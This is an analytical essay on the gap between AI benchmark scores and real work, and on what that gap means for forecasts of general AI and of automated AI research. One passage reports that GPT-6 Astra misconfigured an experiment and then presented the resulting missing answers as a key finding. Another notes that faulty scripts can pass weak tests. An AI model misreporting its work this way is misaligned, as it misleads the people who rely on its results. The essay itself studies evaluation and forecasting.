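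Anthropic also finds that the physical work beyond robots' abilities has shrunk by about 2% a year. A quarter of physical tasks remain beyond them, and halving that share would take about 34 years at this rate. The estimate is based on a long history of specialised machines, so progress may be faster if general-purpose models keep improving at controlling robots. Like other exposure scores, the index does not measure success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

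Running such a set need not be very expensive. In one of the robot-arm studies mentioned earlier, an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. At 30 minutes and $30 per attempt, trying each of 220 tasks three times would take 330 hours and cost about $20,000 per model, much less than expert grading on GDPval. The larger costs would be building 220 realistic workplaces, resetting them after each attempt and repairing what the robot breaks. Some tasks, such as lifting a patient, would be too dangerous to test realistically with a robot that often fails.

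Work with people is also expensive to test because it takes up other people's time. If real people played the 15 colleagues in ORGWorld for all 56 days, each model would need 7,560 hours of their time. At GDPval's implied wage of $47 an hour, that is about $355,000 per model, although the colleagues would not be busy all day. Developers therefore use simulated colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026) lists ways to keep them consistent, such as controlling when they act and what they can see, or checking every run. It adds that these controls do not measure how realistic the simulated people are.

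Simulated colleagues can still reveal some weaknesses. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 put its first question about a topic to the right person 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, and agents often failed to follow up on questions that a colleague had put off. A test like this measures how well agents exchange information, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could win a client's trust or settle a dispute, since real people remember how others have treated them and have their own interests.

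These gaps are likely to make forecasts of general AI too early, because the work that benchmarks leave out includes much of the work that AI is likely to master last. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could already do or speed up tasks that take up about 80% of working time, and that the remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or require physical skills that robots lack.

### Designing sets that can be extended and renewed

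A larger task set is not necessarily better, because a program may check only a small part of what a task requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) is the current version of the paper with the 18 work activities. It proposes that developers first choose an activity and the conditions in which people do it, then specify what the next person in the process needs to receive, and only then write checks for the parts that matter.

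Hua and colleagues show why the order matters with APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark of software engineering tasks. One task is to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. They wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, because the tests checked that a correctly formatted file had arrived but never compared it with the original list. One additional check caught all three. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could deliver wrong data and still pass.

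Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the task required something that the tests did not check. They distinguish it from a scope boundary, where the benchmark was never designed to test something. In one GDPval task, for example, the model has to produce a tool to assess the risk of giving a grant to an applicant. In a real grant office somebody would also have to approve the tool and file it, but the task ends when the model hands it over. Developers can often close an evaluation gap with a few lines of code, but a scope boundary requires either new tasks or a forecaster who does not treat the score as evidence about the whole job.

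Task sets also need renewal, because models may learn published tasks in training and eventually solve the rest. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of Agents' Last Exam. They plan to move private tasks into the public set over time, replace retired tasks and keep accepting new workflows from experts. Renewal protects the scores but makes trends harder to interpret, since a change in score may come from the new tasks. For example, METR's switch to a set of 228 tasks made recent progress look considerably faster. Developers can measure this effect by testing several older models on both versions.

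OpenAI suggests that once models regularly beat the experts on GDPval, graders could compare new models with a strong older model instead. The win rate would then never saturate, but it would no longer measure how models compare with people. A forecaster whose threshold is human performance would also need to keep the original comparison and pay experts to continue grading it.

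## The gap between gradable tasks and ordinary work

Expert graders are expensive, so most benchmarks use gradable tasks, whose results can be checked cheaply and clearly, usually by a program. A lot of ordinary work can't be checked this way. To apply a benchmark trend to that work, a forecaster has to know how much worse models do at it and whether the gap is growing. A constant gap delays every forecast milestone by the same amount of time, while a growing gap delays later milestones more.

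### Why gradable tasks dominate

The simplest reason benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade is cost. A program can grade a thousand attempts at a software task cheaply, while expert grading on GDPval costs more than $90,000 per model. But someone has to define what counts as correct, so developers choose tasks with a clear goal and avoid those on which competent people might disagree. This raises the level of a trend, because models do better when the goal is clear, but it doesn't change the slope if old and new models benefit equally.

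AI companies also like gradable tasks because they can train models on them. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that is fast, cheap to run and hard to fool, and a program that scores a benchmark can often serve as that grader. Models then improve faster at gradable tasks than at other work, so a trend based on gradable tasks is too steep for work in general, and the forecast error grows over time. If horizons double every four months on gradable tasks and every six months elsewhere, the gap widens by a factor of two in one year and eight in three. Such training may explain why Epoch AI found its acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

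Reinforcement learning could instead have given gradable tasks a single large boost. The gap would stay constant afterwards, but a trend fitted across the boost would still be too steep.

Benchmark developers also tend to pick tasks that are slightly too hard for current models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers often base difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do. This is useful for comparing models, but it distorts estimates of how much work models can do and how fast that amount is growing. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks. Models can do 20 of them now, will be able to do another 30 within two years, and will need much longer for the remaining 50. A benchmark made from the 30 tasks goes from 0% to 100% in two years, while the share of the occupation's tasks that models can do goes from 20% to 50%. The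 benchmark score is lower than that share at the start, higher at the end, and rises more than three times as fast.

### Messy tasks and finished work

Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness, and their results suggested that AI systems perform worse on messier tasks but improve at nearly the same rate as on tidier ones. In the first version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the rated tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result therefore covers only the tidier half of the scale, and forecasters who apply it to research or management are extrapolating.

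METR has also compared automated tests with people's judgment of the work as a whole. In August 2025 it reported on giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read the code, they found none of it ready to use. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting. Even where the code passed every test, an experienced developer would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes to finish it, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken from scratch.

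The model had therefore done much of the work on those tasks, but its success rate was 38% or zero, depending on the grader. A success rate of zero isn't enough to calculate a time horizon, so this experiment shows a gap in level but not its size.

A larger METR study from March 2026 gives a better estimate of the gap. Maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, reviewed patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. This figure accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches METR showed them, all of which the projects had accepted. A forecast that requires AI to satisfy a reviewer 80% of the time may therefore set a higher standard than people meet.

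The March study also found that the share of patches maintainers would accept rose by about ten percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests. METR considered this result only suggestive, but it is some of the most direct evidence for a growing gap because the same patches received both grades, so differences between tasks cannot explain it.

### Tasks that require judgement

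Software patches can be graded with tests, but in 2026 METR began to use tasks that no program could grade sensibly. The same model sometimes did well on the first kind of task and poorly on the second. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with its software tasks, but judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

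For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. METR's November update added two judgement tasks. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

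The result for the evaluations is second-hand too. Forecasters should also be careful with it because "useful" is a high standard and work that falls short gets no partial credit. If last year's models produced nonsense and this year's produced evaluations that needed another day's work, both would score zero. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so repeated zeros on one task do not mean that progress has stopped. But METR has not used these tasks for long enough to produce a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for software.

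Scoring arguments is a better task for forecasting because a model can come gradually closer to human scores. It also shows that tasks can be hard to grade in different ways. Once people have agreed on scores for a collection of arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs, and a company could train on the result. Designing a useful evaluation has no agreed answer to compare against. A forecaster might therefore expect models to match people at scoring arguments before designing evaluations, even though both tasks require judgement.

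### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

Companies that build AI can also draw evidence from the tasks their employees hand to agents every day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. The two horizons in the table below are rough calculations from those estimates.

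| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses METR's success curve and assumes typical task lengths of 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the middle of each group's range. These lengths are one doubling apart, so the curve's steepness, β, is the difference between the two groups' log-odds of success. For October, the log-odds are ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, so β is about 0.46 and the 50% horizon is 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46), or 2.2 hours.

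The best public models METR has tested have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, about 12 times as long as the internal horizon. The internal horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months. This is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

The 80% horizon, by contrast, barely moved, and at that rate it would double only every 19 months. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from success rates of 13% to 46%. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been under six minutes, and it would have doubled every four and a half months since then. Results for much shorter tasks would give a better estimate.

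The success rates depend on how OpenAI counts. According to its September report, an AI agent sorts the delegated tasks, judges whether they succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and 46% of the others succeeded, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere between 37% and 57%. The uncertain cases probably include many that are hard to grade, so even these data from real work over-represent gradable tasks.

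The success rate also depends on whether human help is allowed. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If exactly half of the successes in October had needed help, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents and people together completed 70%. The unaided rate counts a task as a failure of the agent whether the intervention corrected a mistake, supplied a fact the researcher forgot to mention, or changed the goal halfway through. METR's tasks avoid the last two kinds of intervention because they come with complete instructions.

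Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports a success rate of 79% for checks on training runs, compared with 25% for complex coding on inference. If both kinds of task were equally long and β were 0.46, this difference would equal more than five doublings of the time horizon, a factor of about 39. The inference tasks may well be longer, so the real factor is probably smaller. One of the weakest results is for code, which a program can test, so gradability alone doesn't explain where agents do badly.

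This variation makes the rise since March harder to interpret because the mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI notes. With success rates of 79% and 25%, raising the share of training-run checks from 20% to 40% would lift the average from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models. Researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which raises the average. They also become more ambitious, which lowers it. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging four or more agents at once. Someone with that many agents can give one of them a task that is unlikely to succeed. Such tasks lower the average success rate even when they are worth trying.

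### Work that nobody delegates

Delegated tasks are only part of a researcher's job. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote at OpenAI in August. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

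Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects this division of labour to last. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they still have to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. On this view, people would remain the bottleneck even if AI succeeded at every delegated task. The argument is plausible for the near future, but it doesn't show that the work in between will stay hard to delegate. OpenAI's researchers already delegate higher-level and longer tasks than they did in January.

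Anthropic's measure of its own progress covers more of the job. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share grew at least 26-fold in six months, while OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven. The two figures measure different things, so neither company's pace can be inferred from the other's. A model's share of the work can rise quickly because people change their habits, even when its chance of success on a given task rises slowly.

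### Two-thirds of the marks at Epoch AI

For the Epoch Automation Reports of October 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the right tools. Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work.

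The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues emphasise that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected any of the work or asked for changes if an employee had handed it in. The score also doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the tasks, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, they came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

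One failure shows why a program would have struggled to grade this work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report might have passed the work. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a far too cluttered chart, while the human designer drew a simple one. Overall, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

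Even this test has the selection problem described above. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If simple charts had stayed in as a sixth category with full marks, the average would have been 71% instead of 65%. Removing tasks as soon as models master them keeps the score low and makes progress look too slow. Leaving out tasks far beyond current models has the opposite effect.

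The reports do not yet show a trend. When the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job in February, the models failed every task. By that pass-or-fail standard, they still failed all the remaining tasks in October, and the only visible progress was on the chart-making task, which Epoch AI had removed. Under the rubric, however, they earned most of the marks. A forecaster needs at least two rounds of the same tasks, graded with the same rubric, to estimate the rate of progress.

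### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the internal data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Besides the gaps mentioned near the start, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, Naam gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable.

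Naam blames the gap on the selection of gradable tasks, but credits METR with trying to improve its tasks and does not fault the forecasters, who had no real-world data when they built their models.

The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker than the internal side. The 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, but at 50% success. In METR's original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, which would put these models at roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. If METR's newest measurements are right, Naam's estimate for 1 September is therefore about four to six times too long, and the gap to OpenAI's 12 minutes is 22- to 34-fold instead of 133-fold.

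The smaller ratios pass this check. If the internal horizons are the same in both of Naam's comparisons, the 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, and the 41-fold gap implies 6.2 hours for Google's. Both horizons are within the range that METR's measurements suggest. Noise in the index cannot explain a gap this large. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 points on the index, while the 90% interval for a leading model is 6.5 points wide.

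A difference in units could explain much more. METR's human times come mostly from people new to the task, who can take five to 18 times as long as someone who knows the project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take on a task inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether that person is an experienced employee or a newcomer. If it's an experienced employee, a task labeled as two hours might count as ten hours or more on METR's scale. This alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Whichever it is, a forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace experienced staff has to correct for experience, because those employees are the standard.

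Naam also considers the objection that some tasks are impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system or to make an unworkable idea work. Such requests cap the success rate, which affects the 80% horizon most. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Under the 15% assumption, leaving out the impossible tasks would raise the October success rates to 54% and 41%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 3.5 hours, and the 80% horizon would double from 16 minutes to 33, which accounts for one of the five doublings in Naam's gap.

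Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This cannot affect the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare models from the same company. It could affect the 133-fold gap, because the best model on 1 September may not have been one that OpenAI's researchers were using. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises the company's redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so publication might not have settled the matter.

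The choice of delegated tasks is the hardest problem to correct for because it could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers avoid giving agents work they expect the agents to fail at, which makes the internal horizon too long as a measure of the whole job. They may also give agents vague requests that no evaluator would put in a benchmark. Similar results for OpenAI and Google make it less likely that one company's habits produced the gap, although the two companies could share those habits.

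### Whether the gap is constant or growing

After these checks, the gap is still probably about tenfold at 50% success and 20- to 30-fold at 80%, though some of it comes from different units and impossible tasks. It is much less certain that the gap is growing. Naam says it is, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict.

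Four months is too short to establish this. At METR's pace, a horizon grows 2.2-fold in that time. Even if the internal horizon had not grown at all, the gap would have widened only by that factor, which is slightly more than the effect of 15% of tasks being impossible. A modest change in researchers' requests over the summer could produce or hide such a difference. The 33-fold and 133-fold gaps are not evidence of growth either, because the two ratios use different models on the benchmark side.

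The longer record, from March to October at 50% success, suggests that the gap grew more slowly, if at all. With doubling times of 3.6 months on METR's tasks and five months on OpenAI's, the gap would double about every 13 months. But METR's headline figures from November 2025 and November 2026 also imply one doubling every five months. A forecaster who uses that as the benchmark pace would find no growth in the gap.

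The table shows how long models would take to reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, under each assumption.

| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, constant gap | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, growing gap | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 31 months |

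A constant gap delays the date by about 13 months, whatever task length the forecaster chose as the threshold. A growing gap delays it by 22 months for this threshold and by more for a higher one. The uncertainty is far greater at 80% success. Starting from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, models would reach the threshold in less than three years at METR's pace, but would take more than 14 years if that horizon kept doubling only every 19 months. The second figure depends on the weak estimate that changed completely when one success rate moved by two percentage points.

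Other evidence is divided on whether the gap is constant or growing. METR found in 2025 that models were far worse at computer use than at software tasks but improved at a similar rate on both. Models also kept pace on tasks that were only slightly messy. These results fit a constant gap, but the maintainers' reviews of software patches and the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics fit a growing one. The judgement tasks, which differ most from ordinary benchmarks, have no trend yet.

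A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that dates based on gradable tasks are at least several months too early for ordinary work, and should treat slower progress on ordinary work as a serious possibility without assuming it. OpenAI or Google could test for this by giving each new model the same sample of delegated tasks, including ones with uncertain outcomes, and having people grade the results. If the gap doubles every 13 months and each estimate of it could be wrong by a factor of two, detecting that growth would take well over a year.

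## From task scores to a date for general AI

A forecaster who has a date for each task family must still choose an aggregation rule and a threshold. The aggregation rule combines those dates into one forecast for work as a whole. The threshold sets how much of the work models must do, and how well, to count as general AI.

### Half of the work or all of it

On METR's 2025 figures, models would reach a month-long horizon 2.2 years from July 2025 in software, 4.1 years in computer use and 11.1 years in driving. If these three task families made up all human work, and models could take over a family once its horizon reached a month, the date when models could do half of the work, or 80% of it, would depend on each family's share of the total.

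| Weights for software, computer use and driving | Half of the work | 80% of the work | All of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 years | 4.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 4.1 years | 11.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 0.05, 0.3, 0.65 | 11.1 years | 11.1 years | 11.1 years |

The weights are invented, but those in the bottom row are plausible. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites an estimate that remote work accounts for about 35% of tasks in the US economy, which leaves 65% for everything else. The AI systems are the same in all three rows, but the date when they can do half of the work is autumn 2027, summer 2029 or summer 2036, depending on the weights. In the middle row, software and computer use add up to exactly half, so a definition that requires more than half moves the date from 4.1 years away to 11.1.

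A forecast that uses only one family of tasks gives that family a weight of 1. In an example Ho relays from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, measuring time horizons on chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and today's programs horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative.

Requiring all of the work gives 11.1 years whatever the weights are, so the forecaster doesn't have to defend them. But the date then depends entirely on the slowest family. On Roth's newer data, Tesla's software would reach a month-long horizon in the second half of 2028. That would make computer use the slowest family and move the date for all work from 2036 to mid-2029. If the forecaster added nursing, which has no measured trend, the rule would give no date.

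Averaging the horizons avoids both problems, but it lets a very long horizon in one domain offset short ones in the others. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted geometric mean of the three horizons reaches a month after 3.3 years. By then the software horizon would be about 1,600 hours, but the computer-use horizon would be 32 hours and the driving horizon less than seven, so half of the work would still be out of reach.

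A stricter threshold delays the slow families most. If models have to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, each family needs another 2.3 doublings (with β at 0.6). Those doublings take nine months in software and computer use but almost four years in driving, which pushes the date for all work from 11.1 years away to 14.9.

For software, Cotra doubts that the threshold needs to be very high. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long project, and a written plan may even improve it. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some of them could act as managers and divide a project of any size among the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. The question matters a lot for the date. From 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling, models would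 reach 80 hours in less than six months and a working year of 2,000 hours in 22. ("Consistently" asks for more than 50% success, which would add some months to both.)

### Why one slow task can hold back an economy

Economists have an argument for looking at the slowest family. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as links in a chain. In its simplest form, their formula for total output is

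Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where each numbered Y is the output of one task and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below 1. Total output can then never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines do an infinite amount of everything else.

Take σ = 0.5 and let software, computer use and driving account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the economy. The formula becomes

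Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.3/b + 0.2/c)

where a, b and c are the outputs of the three families compared with today's. If machines multiply software and computer use by 100 and driving stays as it is, total output grows only 4.8-fold. Multiplying them by a million instead raises this to 5. With a hundredfold increase in driving as well, the total would grow a hundredfold.

This example keeps the number of drivers fixed. If everyone who used to do the other work became a driver, there would be five times as much driving and the limit would rise from 5 to 25. How limiting a weak link is therefore depends on whether people can move into the work that machines can't do, and moving into driving is easier than moving into surgery.

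Jones and Tonetti support the idea with US data. They estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the growth in overall productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared, even with the same improvement in machines. One weakness of the evidence is that they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

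They project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, they project that incomes will explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as subject to change. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November.

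Critics mostly accept the formula and dispute the dates that go into it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In the worked example, this would be a dispute about when AI will master the driving family of tasks.

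A task can be a weak link for decades without being one forever. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes this distinction for physical work. People may keep physical jobs when computing power is limited because automating those jobs costs too much. But if computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential task is impossible to automate at any cost. That is a very strong assumption, and it isn't needed for a forecast of the next 15 years.

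The weak-link argument is about output, so it suits a forecast of economic growth better than a forecast of what AI can do. It also does not apply to every kind of harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking a single link can do great damage, and that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system. A forecaster worried about such an attack should use the date for the fastest relevant family, which is 2.2 years away in the example.

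### Whether automated AI research would speed up everything else

Every date in the worked example depends on the assumption that each family keeps its own pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who like Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that assumption to fail. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI has fully automated AI research. He expects that limitations of today's systems, such as how much data they need to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly.

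Suppose AI research becomes automatic when software reaches its threshold, after 2.2 years. At the old pace, driving would need another 8.9 years, reaching its threshold after 11.1 years in total. If progress doubled in speed, the total would fall to 6.7 years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who argued against Kokotajlo in the debate, describes the strong version of the idea as something like ten years of progress in six months. At that rate, driving would follow software within half a year, and the weights would hardly matter. The choice of tasks outside AI research therefore matters only if the feedback from automated research is weak or moderate.

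Erdil thinks the evidence for the strong version is insufficient and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. One reason for doubt is that AI research is itself made up of tasks, so it can have its own weak links. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this. If the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, it eventually limits the overall pace, however fast the automated part becomes. In this model, smarter AI also can't sustain exponential growth without gains in efficiency, because a company can then run only a fixed number of automated researchers.

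In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to speed up without more staff or computing power. Progress speeds up if making existing algorithms 1% more efficient helps researchers find new improvements more than 1% faster. Part of this effect is direct, since past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The rest comes from more capable models, which help with the research. If the two parts are 0.4% and 0.3%, for example, progress slows down.

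Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that, for AI progress to reach a self-sustaining acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so a year's progress multiplies research productivity by 3.3, compared with the required 7.1. They stress that the data are poor and that the 9% figure has been rising.

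They also consider the case in which feedback is strong but narrow, so that models become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Progress on software tasks would then speed up, while the dates for computer use and driving would stay roughly the same, and the forecast would depend even more on the choice of tasks.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published seven weeks later, is the main evidence that feedback has already begun. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed in its 1.9-fold estimate. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, cautions that Anthropic redacted the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Since most tests in the company's index are gradable, the measured acceleration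 may also be of the narrow kind.

### Three forecasts compared

Recent forecasts of general AI range from 2027 to 2040. They differ in their tasks, their threshold for general AI, and their method of projecting from task scores to that threshold.

| Forecast | Tasks | Threshold | Bridge | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI research, from Anthropic's index and estimates of AI's help to staff | A company does better with only automated researchers than with the best humans and no AI | Extending recent trends, with feedback | 2027 |
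| METR, February 2026 | AI research as a whole, with no benchmark | More than 99% of the work is automated | A curve from computing power and efficiency to automation | 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | All work, with no fixed set | Full automation | Judgement, with doubts about feedback | 2040 |

The AI Futures Project has changed the evidence behind its forecasts several times. Its December 2025 model used METR's coding time horizons to date the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required horizon from three years to one, both at 80% success, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The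 lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which alone would bring the date forward by six to nine months if the doubling time stayed constant at either four or 5.5 months.

By August the group had lost confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, question whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They prefer to extend uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so the time to the threshold is

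months = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U the uplift of an automated coder and D the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, 20 and five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

The threshold now matters little, since raising U from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the result is very sensitive to today's uplift, and people disagree about what that uplift is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in April, while the low end of a METR study was 1.04, which METR considers too low because of who took part. With D at five months, an uplift of 4 gives 13 months and an uplift of 1.04 gives 44.

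In November, Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. The share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from using only the runs of the group's full model in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic or the same METR assessment, which was the biggest single influence on the forecast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The group has moved away from coding horizons, but its date still depends largely on tasks that can be graded.

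METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids benchmarks altogether. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, uses eight parameters where the AI Futures model has 33. The automated share of AI research is

f = 1 / (1 + (E₀/E)^v)

where E is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the software, E₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v sets how quickly improvement turns into automation. As in METR's success curve, each further step towards 100% is harder.

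Kwa lets 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. To get from 50% to 99%, E has to grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the low end and about 240 million at the high end. With a threshold of 90%, the factors would be 27 and about 10,000. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes at least as much proportional growth in E as going from 50% to 90%. The parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. For example, AI never automates all of the research in the model, and the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

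Erdil's forecast isn't based on a formula or task set that someone could check. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed, so the forecast doesn't seem to rest on pessimism about robots. The same AI should be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop.

### How much of the difference comes from the tasks

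The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027, while METR forecasts 2032. That gap makes up five of the 13 years between the earliest and latest dates, and a wider range of work can't explain it because both forecasts are about the same occupation. METR's model is nine months older, uses a cautious threshold and rules out some of the feedback.

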